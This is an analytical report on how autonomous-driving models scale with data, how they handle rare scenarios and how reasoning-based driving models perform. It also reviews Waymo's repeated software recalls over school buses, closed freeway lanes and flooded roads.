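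### What happens when driving models get more data

Waymo has run the largest published experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers, cut into 541 million examples, to train 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each model used five seconds of movement to predict the next eleven seconds for eight road users. The models received a simplified description of the road, the traffic lights and everyone's positions, not camera images.

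The prediction loss fell as a power law of computing power. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44, where C is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation therefore calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. These published exponents describe how to divide computation between model size and data. They do not directly measure how fast errors fall, so comparing 0.44 with Mobileye's 0.1 does not show that driving models learn quickly.

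For the same amount of training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so driving needed far more data relative to model size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because recordings consist mostly of uneventful driving, such as going straight, and a model needs many of them to learn the less common manoeuvres. Mobileye, a competitor, makes a stronger version of the same complaint.

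They also tested the models in closed-loop simulation, where the car's choices affect what happens next. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as computation rose, whereas earlier studies had often found that better predictions did not lead to better driving. However, the curves that fitted best levelled off at a failure rate above zero. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this limit may come from the limited data or the simplified input, and they say their experiments cover too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving failures.

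Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's own summary of the study, makes the bolder claim that developers can "begin to know with certainty" that more and better data and models improve performance. The study supports this for average performance in simulation. It does not report rare dangerous scenarios separately, and it counts collisions and overcautious waits together as failures.

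Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, got a less encouraging result at the chip maker NVIDIA. They trained a network to go directly from camera images to a path, using data sets of 16 to 8,192 hours, each twice the size of the one before. They mainly measured the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions after three seconds. The part of this error above a floor fell with an exponent of about 0.4, much faster than Mobileye's theory suggests.

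From 8,192 hours of data, a further 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent about 29,000 and 5 per cent about 273,000. According to the fitted curve, no amount of data would improve this network by more than about 7 per cent. These projections may still underestimate the data needed, because a curve fitted to the smaller data sets predicted that the network would need 4,793 hours to reach an accuracy that took 8,192.

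A larger network matched the smaller one's best accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data, so much of the floor on the smaller network's error came from its size rather than from the driving itself. Accuracy improved more slowly for lane changes, which made up 3 per cent of the data, than for lane keeping, which made up 92 per cent. Both manoeuvres are far more common than fatal crashes.

In closed-loop simulation, the NVIDIA models stopped improving at 256 hours of training data. They left the drivable area about once a kilometre on motorways with little traffic. Neither a larger planning component nor altered training images helped. The two companies' results aren't directly comparable, because Waymo's models received clean descriptions of the scene and NVIDIA's had to interpret simulated images. Naumann and colleagues give a partial explanation that applies to any system trained only by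 imitation. A small error takes the car to a position that careful drivers rarely occupy, such as the edge of the lane. Recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of how to get back, and another ten thousand hours of the same driving would add few more.

### Looking for rare cases instead of waiting for them

Ordinary driving dilutes the useful examples, so developers try to change the mixture. The simplest way is reweighting, which means repeating rare clips. In the Mobileye example with d at 1,000, raising a case's frequency from one in a million to one in a thousand reduces the required training from a billion steps to a thousand. Kunstner and colleagues also found that giving rare classes more weight improved plain SGD.

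Reweighting can't add variety. A model that trains on the same three clips of a hand-held sign thousands of times may learn to recognize the three street corners instead of the sign. If training gives too much weight to people stepping into the road, the car may also brake for people who are only standing near it. Crash recordings alone are not enough either. Liu and Feng argue that the data must include near misses, since the model needs to learn which actions worked as well as which failed.

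More clips have to come from a fleet, and a large fleet makes recording much easier than the hours above suggest. Mobileye says it receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. If each drove 25 miles a day, they would cover 200 million miles together, and an event that occurs once in 97 million miles would happen to the fleet about twice a day. The difficulty is knowing which seconds to keep. Liu and Feng describe Tesla's "shadow mode", which compares what the software would have done with what the human driver did and treats disagreement as a sign of an interesting case. This method misses cases where the software matches the driver by luck. If the car in front has already stopped for the road worker, the human and the software both stop, even if the software has not recognised the sign.

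Mobileye's tool Meteor, described in *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), starts from the current model's failures. A model that handles both images and language has already described every clip in the database. For each failure, an automated agent proposes a cause, such as the detector missing people whose legs are hidden. The agent then searches the database with phrases like "torso visible, no legs" and runs the detector on the clips it finds. If the detector does significantly worse on these clips than on average, the agent accepts the explanation and sends the clips for training.

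The average error across all training data gives almost no weight to a rare scenario, such as a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore also propose changing the training goal, to minimise the average error within whichever named scenario currently has the highest average error. Averaging within a scenario protects training from single mislabelled clips, which would dominate if the algorithm focused on the worst individual example.

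This is a sensible answer to the problem they pose, but they don't report in either essay how far Meteor reduced failures or whether it made ordinary driving worse. Waymo describes a similar cycle. An automated "Critic" searches millions of road miles a week for poor driving, and engineers retrain the models on what it finds. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives no measured gain from this cycle either.

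Academic evidence supports the same conclusion. Baniodeh and colleagues report that Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained on 4 million demonstrations covering 23 types of scenario and achieved significant gains by increasing the share of long-tail scenarios. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, in the same work, adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. This suggests that an hour of well-chosen data is more useful than an hour of ordinary driving, though neither summary gives the size of the difference.

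Waymo has good reason to promote the value of its driving miles, but it does not expect them to supply training data for every scenario. It credits scaling with much of its progress, yet calls it "impossible to find every edge case on the road". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued that relying on a single end-to-end system adds risk. Waymo, like Mobileye, competes with companies that rely on such systems.

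Searching a fleet's recordings can reduce the number of sightings a model needs, but not to zero. Meteor needs a recorded failure before it can name a scenario, and Mobileye says the tool is designed to ignore "black swans", combinations of conditions too unusual to recur. When the first electric scooters appeared, a search for "person standing on a small moving platform" would have found nothing in the previous year's recordings.

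## Can a system handle a situation it was never trained on?

The first drivers to meet an electric scooter had not trained for one either. Most of them presumably saw a person coming faster than anyone walks, and waited. If people can cope without having practised every situation, coverage of data may be the wrong goal for machines too. Spelled out, the argument makes four claims:

1. People drive acceptably in situations they have never met before.
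2. They do so with general knowledge of the world, most of which they did not learn by driving.
3. A driving model can acquire comparable knowledge from data other than driving.
4. The model will use that knowledge when it drives.

If all four are true, a model could behave acceptably even without type coverage in its driving data. Some developers are working from this assumption. Kannan (2026), a vice president at the driverless-car company Motional, writes in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that it is impossible to devise a protocol for every edge case. Kannan wants models to reason through an unfamiliar situation as a human driver would.

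### What people do when they meet something new

Human drivers could hardly average 97 million miles per death if they failed in every new situation, though that average doesn't show how often they fail in unfamiliar ones. They plausibly rely on general knowledge. Someone who starts to drive at seventeen has spent years watching people carry, wave and drop things, and doesn't need a driving lesson to know that a person holding a loose pole can move it.

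Koopman agrees that drivers eventually meet something new and cope with it. He thinks they manage partly because they understand the world well enough to extrapolate accurately, and partly because they sense that something is wrong and reduce the risk while they work out what to do. Sensing trouble takes much less understanding than extrapolating. A driver who cannot tell why someone is holding a pole in the road can slow down and watch until the pole turns and its sign becomes visible. Koopman argues that machine learning has no common sense and tends to be over-confident on edge cases. If a model classifies the road worker as a pedestrian with high confidence, nothing prompts the car to wait.

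His reply shows a gap in the argument from human drivers, because general knowledge is not enough unless the model also detects when a situation falls outside that knowledge. But he is describing a tendency of current models, and engineers are working on ways for a car to detect when it is uncertain and call for help.

### How general knowledge gets into a driving model

A vision-language model learns from very large collections of images and text and can answer questions about a picture. Those collections may well include descriptions of road workers turning a sign from "stop" to "slow", even if no test car has ever recorded this. A vision-language-action (VLA) model builds on a vision-language model and also outputs a path for the car.

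*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a driving model that receives recent video from two front cameras, the car's own recent movement and, optionally, a route instruction. The model first writes a short explanation, for instance that the car should move right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane. A second network, the trajectory decoder, then refines random numbers in ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for each tenth of a second. Together, the pairs define the car's path for about the next six seconds. The decoder has access to the processed video as well as the explanation, so the design does not force it to follow the explanation.

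NVIDIA started from Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that had already learned from 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. Training then had three stages:

1. The model learned to predict the paths of human drivers. NVIDIA's full data set holds 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities.
2. It learned to write explanations from a set of 700,000 clips labelled with a driving decision and its causes. People labelled or checked roughly a tenth of such data, and general-purpose models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. The causes had to be visible before the decision, since the car cannot react to something that has not happened yet.
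3. In reinforcement learning, it earned rewards for explanations that another model graded highly, for paths that matched their explanations, and for smooth, collision-free paths close to the human driver's.

Waymo's research model EMMA similarly builds on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a stripped-down version, NaiveEMMA, which is Gemini Flash trained further on about 2,000 clips of rare driving situations, with none of Waymo's internal driving data. It receives one combined image from eight cameras, the car's recent movement and a command such as "go left", and it outputs a path for the next five seconds without an explanation.

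### Tests made of rare situations

Xu and colleagues built WOD-E2E (Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving) as a benchmark for rare situations. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving logs, software selected 0.1 per cent of the miles as unusual, and human reviewers kept 30 per cent of those. The published set has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds in 11 categories, including construction, debris and cyclists losing control.

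The test is open-loop, meaning the model proposes a path from recorded images but the car never drives it. For each scene, human raters have scored three possible paths on a scale of 0 to 10. If the model's path is close enough to a rated one, it receives that path's score. At higher speeds, close enough means within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthways after five seconds. Further away, the score falls steeply, but never below 4.

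| Model | Includes a language model? | Score on WOD-E2E |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | yes | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | no | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | yes | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | no | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | yes | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | no | 7.543 |

The models with a language model do not consistently outscore those without one, which suggests that general knowledge from pretraining is not decisive in rare situations. Swin-Trajectory, a small image network, scored slightly higher than NaiveEMMA, which uses Gemini Flash. Poutine, which does have a language model, scored highest, but its developers used the benchmark's own score as the reward in reinforcement learning. On the separate validation clips, *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) reports 7.96 for a newer model, against 7.91 for the previous best, which did not start from a language model.

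A score near 8 also sounds better than it is, because even a complete failure earns 4 points. A model that scored 10 in two-thirds of the scenes and failed completely in the rest would average 8. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a model turned right where every rated path turned left and received a 4.

The second benchmark, *nuReasoning*, comes from Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated more than 100,000 clips for difficulty from 1 to 10, and human experts confirmed about 82 per cent of those rated 5 or above. Most of the resulting 20,000 clips are only moderately unusual, with 81 per cent rated 5 or 6 and 0.4 per cent rated 9 or 10.

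This test is open-loop too, with other road users repeating their recorded movements. A path's score is

C · R · (0.3P + 0.2S + 0.5H)

where C is 0 for an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 for one with a fixed object and 1 otherwise. R is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it leaves it. P measures progress, S smoothness, and H how close the path ends to where the human driver went. Because C and R multiply everything else, a comfortable path that hits a pedestrian scores zero.

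The best model, the researchers' own nuVLA, averaged 73.09 out of 100. The same network trained without labelled explanations averaged 64.98, so the labels added about eight points. But the best model's average for C was 96.25 per cent, so its path led to an at-fault collision in at least one clip in 27. This isn't a crash rate, because a real car makes a new plan several times a second and other drivers react.

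*nuReasoning* also tested how much general-purpose models know about driving before any special training. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right combination of speed and steering in 44 per cent of multiple-choice questions, but its estimates of an object's distance were within a metre plus 5 per cent of the true value only 14 per cent of the time. After training on the benchmark's data, a much smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, went from getting 10 per cent of distances right to 75 per cent, though some of that gain may come from learning the expected form of answer. General pretraining seems to teach a model much about what is in a scene but little about where things are, and driving requires both.

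### The gap between rare and ordinary scenes

Neither WOD-E2E nor *nuReasoning* includes ordinary driving in its test set, so their scores do not measure how much worse models do in rare situations than in ordinary ones. *Alpamayo-R1* comes closest to making that comparison. For each scene, the model predicted six paths, and NVIDIA measured the average distance over six seconds between the human driver's path and the closest predicted path.

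| Training | Ordinary scenes | Challenging scenes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m | 0.160 m |
| Paths and explanations | 0.794 m | 0.868 m | 0.074 m |

Training with explanations cut the gap by more than half. The figures overstate the performance of both versions, because each was scored on the best of its six paths, and a car has to pick one without knowing which will turn out best. Both versions also started from the same vision-language model, so NVIDIA measured the benefit of adding explanations to driving data, not the separate value of general knowledge.

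NVIDIA also ran a closed-loop test in 75 simulated scenes. The model left the road 35 per cent less often than a version trained on paths only, and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters with other road users. This is better evidence than measuring the distance from a recorded path, but the 20-second scenes total only 25 minutes of driving, and the other road users followed their recorded movements.

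### When does a scene count as unseen?

Both benchmarks keep some answers private, so a model cannot have memorised the right path for those clips. It is much harder to establish whether its training data included similar situations. Nobody outside Google has a full list of Gemini's training data, and material collected from the web could easily include dashcam videos of fallen cyclists or pages about hand signals. A good result therefore shows that the model can drive through a scene that was missing from its driving data, but not that the situation was new to it.

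The benchmarks are also not designed to test new kinds of situation. *nuReasoning* has the same mix of scenario types in its training and test clips. A stricter experiment would remove one type from training and test on it. The researchers only reduced roadworks from 43 to 20 per cent of the training clips, which removed more than a quarter of all the clips. The overall score fell from 73.09 to 68.12. A related model's success rate at locating objects in scenes without roadworks also fell, from 46 to 33 per cent. Clips of roadworks may therefore teach something useful for other scenes, but the model also had less training data overall, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

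*nuReasoning*'s rule that something unusual must change the car's behaviour adds a bias. Suppose a road worker holds up a sign, but the driver doesn't notice and continues at the same speed. Under the benchmark's rules, this clip should receive a low rating, even though a safety engineer would want to test this kind of event.

### New cities and countries

A company that wants to open a service in a new city without collecting data there needs a system that can drive in places where it has not trained. NVIDIA kept all its test regions out of the training data, so the distances above come from places that were new to Alpamayo-R1. This is encouraging, but *Alpamayo-R1* gives no matching figure for familiar places, so it is unknown how much performance drops in a new region. The training data also came from 25 countries, so a test region may have been similar to one in the training data. WOD-E2E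 also has several cities that appear only in its test set, but Xu and colleagues do not give separate scores for them.

*nuReasoning* reports a test in which nuVLA was trained on NAVSIM, an older collection of mostly ordinary driving, and then tested on the *nuReasoning* data set of rare driving clips without further training. It scored 52.63, compared with 64.98 for the same network trained on *nuReasoning* clips. In the other direction, a model trained on the rare clips scored 72.73 on NAVSIM, which uses a separate scale, compared with 81.95 for one trained on NAVSIM. Much of the skill carried over, but the loss was substantial. The data sets also differ in their cameras and in how common difficult scenes are, so geography explains at most part of the loss.

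NVIDIA's newer model, Alpamayo-1.5, was tested on *nuReasoning* without any training on its clips and scored 50.45, the lowest of all the models. On collisions, however, this model from another fleet scored 90.26 per cent, about the same as the 90.22 per cent of DiffusionDrive, which had trained on the benchmark. Alpamayo-1.5 lost most of its points because its paths ended far from where the human driver had gone. This measure deducts points from a car that stops five metres earlier than a person would, even if stopping there is safe.

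### Does the explanation decide what the car does?

A model can think through a new situation only if its reasoning affects what it does. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the reasoning that four models had written, for example changing "nudge right" to "nudge left", and let each model compute a new path from the same images. They then subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and compared the remaining change in the path with the change caused by blanking out the cameras.

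In Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning of the explanation moved the path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA and ORION, two academic models, the average was about 3 per cent. Deleting their explanations or replacing them with rows of dots raised this to about 16 per cent, so those models depended more on having some text than on what it meant.

An effect of 19 per cent is not trivial when the comparison is with losing all camera images. The most effective edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by about two metres, which could decide whether a car stops before a crossing or on it. Other studies of this model have reached conflicting results. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that the model's explanations had no measurable influence, with nearly identical paths whether they called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration. According to *Drive the Thoughts*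 (2026), a third benchmark, VLADriveBench, found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning does shape its actions, while ORION's does not. The first and third results could be compatible, because a two-metre shift might be small compared with the effect of losing all camera images and still count as a clear change of speed. That would not explain the finding of no influence in *CausalDriveBench*.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited explanations matched the paths. AutoVLA's path ended on the side given in its explanation in 187 of 202 scenes from one data set. Since editing the text hardly changed the path, the two probably agree because both depend on the same images and route instructions. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its explanation in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than a coin toss. Part of the mismatch may come from the measurement, which uses the end of the path. A car that moves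 left around a parked truck and then returns to the middle of its lane may finish on neither side. Even so, a passenger or crash investigator would have good reason to worry about relying on the explanation.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that the models with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give reasons that did not fit their actions. Developers can train for a closer match between reasons and actions, but a training method designed to do this made the paths about 5 per cent less accurate.

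General knowledge may still be useful for driving. A model can use what it has learned without putting it into words, just as people brake before they can say why. *nuReasoning* supports this, because nuVLA gained from labelled explanations even though it wrote none during the test. A version trained to write explanations and use them to plan scored 70.23, compared with 70.91 for the equivalent version that wrote none.

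Writing explanations also takes time. The version with explanations needed 1.7 seconds per decision, and the version without them needed 0.2 seconds. At 15 metres per second, a car travels about 26 metres in 1.7 seconds and 3 metres in 0.2 seconds. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, calls lengthy reasoning in words too slow for real-time driving. Reasoning in words can be faster if the text is short and a separate decoder produces the path. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1, which works this way, took 99 milliseconds in a test car.

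So far, the measured benefit of reasoning comes mainly from training on examples of rare driving situations labeled with explanations. Someone has to record and label those examples first. The method therefore helps a model learn more from each rare clip, but it has not yet been shown to remove the need for such clips.

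## Does training on a known failure remove it?

Rare clips are hardest to find before a failure. Afterward, the operator has a recording of the exact situation its software mishandled, so known failures ought to be comparatively easy to fix. The formula for surprises rested on the assumption that every repair works the first time.

A known failure can recur even after a developer acts on it. Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, drove into closed freeway lanes and entered flooded roads. Waymo identified and acted on each problem, but the school-bus and freeway failures came back.

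### The repair loop

Developers go through roughly the same steps after each failure:

1. Incident: the company's own monitoring, a police citation or a bystander's video brings the failure to light.
2. Diagnosis: engineers replay the recorded sensor data through the software to find out which part of it went wrong.
3. Change: they add clips and retrain a model, rewrite code, or alter how the software weighs one goal against another.
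4. Regression test: they run the new version on the original incident and on a library of older scenarios, in case the change has broken something that used to work. Engineers call such a new fault a regression.
5. Fleet update: they install the new version in stages and watch for the failure to recur.

In the United States, a company must also report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and recall the vehicles. For a robotaxi, the recall is usually a software update that doesn't require a visit to a garage. NHTSA publishes the recall reports, but the manufacturers write them, including the explanations of the defects.

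### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, is extended. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side, close to where children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

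NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, includes Waymo's explanation of the defect. The cars had stopped for the buses, or were about to stop, but then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. The cause involved a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was yielding, its software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive it forward to clear the way.

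The feature already existed, but it caused this behaviour only after a software release dated 20 August 2025. That release, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. To see how such a change can have this effect, suppose, with invented numbers, that the software assigns a penalty of 4 points to driving on. The penalty for waiting is 10 points times the estimated probability that the car is blocking a priority vehicle. If the estimate is 20 per cent, the penalty for waiting is 2 points and the car stays where it is. If a new prediction method raises the estimate to 50 per cent, the penalty for waiting is 5 points and the car drives on, although nobody has changed the rules about school buses.

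Waymo took eight weeks to fix the defect in every affected car, counting from the first known event on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating why cars were passing stopped buses more often. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release the software fix without waiting for the next regular release. After validating the fix, Waymo installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, then filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo linked the defect to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

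The violations continued in Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on its buses. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo had received 20 citations there by 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, for a total of 24. The district counted five violations in the two weeks after 5 November, when Waymo told it that the update was in place. Those five are weaker evidence that the update failed, because the rollout lasted until 17 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

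In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. Waymo later said it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed.

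A session like this can supply useful examples, but it is far too short to prove that a repair works. If each car had approached a bus every two minutes, the two cars would have made 240 approaches. Even with no failures, those approaches would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 80. At that rate, a fleet that meets thousands of school buses a week could commit dozens of violations a week.

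The later violations may not have had the same cause as the earlier ones. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that on 12 January the car stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the priority-vehicle defect, but Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, so at least eight of Austin's had another cause or one that Waymo had not yet established. What the school district treated as one kind of failure, passing a stopped school bus, included several kinds that engineers would distinguish, and the November update mainly repaired one of them.

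On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query is an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It can lead to a new recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's document, reports that NHTSA had identified a large number of incidents, most of them after 17 November 2025. NHTSA has kept the total confidential.

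### Incidents need encounters

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded in a statement that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The company believes that the November update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). In November 2026, it added that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, 2026, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

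The failure rate is the number of violations divided by the number of times a car met a stopped bus and had to wait. Neither "a majority came after the fix" nor "thousands of encounters" gives that rate. Suppose NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, 40 before the fix and 60 after. All the numbers in this table are invented. The last two columns differ only in when the 60 later incidents happened and how many buses the cars met.

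| | Before the repair | After, spread over a year | After, all by the end of February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| School weeks | 9 | 36 | 12 |
| Encounters per week | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Incidents per 10,000 encounters | 22 | 6 | 25 |

The repair removed about three-quarters of the failures in the middle column and none in the last. NHTSA's statement about the majority is consistent with both columns. Waymo's growth makes raw counts even harder to interpret. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, the company's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026. A fleet that drives ten times as much will meet many more buses.

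The comparison with human drivers has the same gap, because it doesn't account for how many of the vehicles that met a stopped bus were Waymo's. Austin's cameras had led to more than 7,000 citations for vehicles of all kinds by January, so Waymo's 24 were about one in 290. If Waymo's cars made up one in a thousand of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, they broke the law more than three times as often as average, but if they made up one in a hundred, they broke it about a third as often. Human drivers don't set a high standard, since five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus on 12 January.

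Assistant Chief Travis Pickford of Austin's police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 per cent of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo kept receiving them. But one person may meet a stopped bus only a few times in a semester, while Waymo is the registered owner of a whole fleet, so the figure shows much less than it seems to about how well people learn from a ticket. Pickford still has a point, because every Waymo car can receive the same repair within days, while human drivers have to learn one at a time.

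Waymo's claim about March deserves more weight than its general assurances. Between 1 December and mid-January, Austin recorded four violations in roughly four school weeks. If violations had continued at one a week, the chance of ten school weeks without any would have been about 1 in 22,000. A complete record with no citations since March would be good evidence that some later change worked, unless the cars were meeting far fewer stopped buses. It would not support the claim that the November 2025 update had solved the problem, because the four violations came after that update.

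Waymo could settle most of this by publishing monthly counts of violations and encounters, where an encounter is a bus for which the car was legally required to stop. Including every bus that drove past in the next lane would make the violation rate look much lower than it was.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo tried more than once to fix its cars' failures on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) begins with six events in Phoenix in April 2026, in which Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. A passenger who rode in a Waymo that month told CBS News that his car had sped up among construction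 signs and flashing lights.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The remedy was new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help.

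Waymo's report gives 25 June as the date of the first return to freeways. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July, in Phoenix. The dates may differ because passenger service resumed later than the first drives.

The problem reappeared within months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says that three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic while debris was cleared, and several officers had to block its path.

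On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV will not lift the ban until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective action that followed the May incidents. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in its other markets.

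Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company called them "largely isolated incidents". Without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, nobody outside Waymo can say whether the June remedy lowered the failure rate. The DMV had less need to know that rate, because expected harm also depends on severity, and a car at freeway speed among road workers could kill several people.

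Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers, and that appears to be the entire driverless fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy for that problem was to keep the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent one.

The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the 8 May crash that led to it. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. It is too early to judge the repair, because Waymo finished updating its software for this problem only on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic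 control*.

### Flooded roads

This report earlier used a flooded road as an example of an input far outside the training data. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car did identify water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) adds that the water washed the car off the road.

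Waymo responded the same day by shrinking the operational design domain. It changed its maps and weather rules so that cars would avoid fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and lists this change as an interim remedy. NHTSA (2026) told Waymo to describe the permanent remedy in an amended report.

A restriction can take effect within hours and needs no new training examples, so it is an attractive first step, but it works only if the operator knows where the water will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the April restrictions were apparently too narrow. By October, Waymo said that it had fixed the problem, and it opened its San Antonio service to all users of its app. The company's claim can be tested only in more heavy rain.

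### Why repairs fail

Conflicting objectives are the best-documented cause. In the school-bus case, Waymo says the cars prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped. Its freeway report lists wrong priorities as one of two possible causes. In the flooded-road case, the software may have weighed the danger of the water against the danger of stopping on a fast road, but this is conjecture because Waymo's report describes only what the car did.

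When a car's priorities are the problem, training clips that only improve recognition do little good. If the car already recognizes a stopped school bus, ten thousand more examples won't change how it behaves. The clips would have to show the two goals in conflict and a car following the right one, or engineers would have to change the priorities directly. Changing priorities also carries risks, since a car that never moves while a stop arm is out may block an ambulance, and one that brakes for every cone may be hit from behind on a freeway.

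Waymo also documents a regression. The yielding feature had been harmless until the August release changed the predictions it relied on. Waymo doesn't explain why its tests missed this, but they may have ended too early. The cars in the school-bus recall usually stopped or slowed first, and so did the car that lost sight of the police officer. A test that counts a success as soon as the car stops would pass any car that stopped first. To catch the fault, a test has to keep the bus waiting as long as real buses wait, with other traffic around it.

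The evidence for missing data is less direct. Waymo acknowledges that its cars failed to recognise closure signs in Phoenix, and a shortage of examples would explain that. Ghosh and colleagues found that recordings from specially equipped fleets under-represent work zones, and Waymo evidently wanted more recordings of bus lights when it went to Austin. But a worn sign, a blocked view or a badly chosen confidence threshold can also cause a recognition failure. Waymo has not said that its training data lacked examples of closed ramps or school buses.

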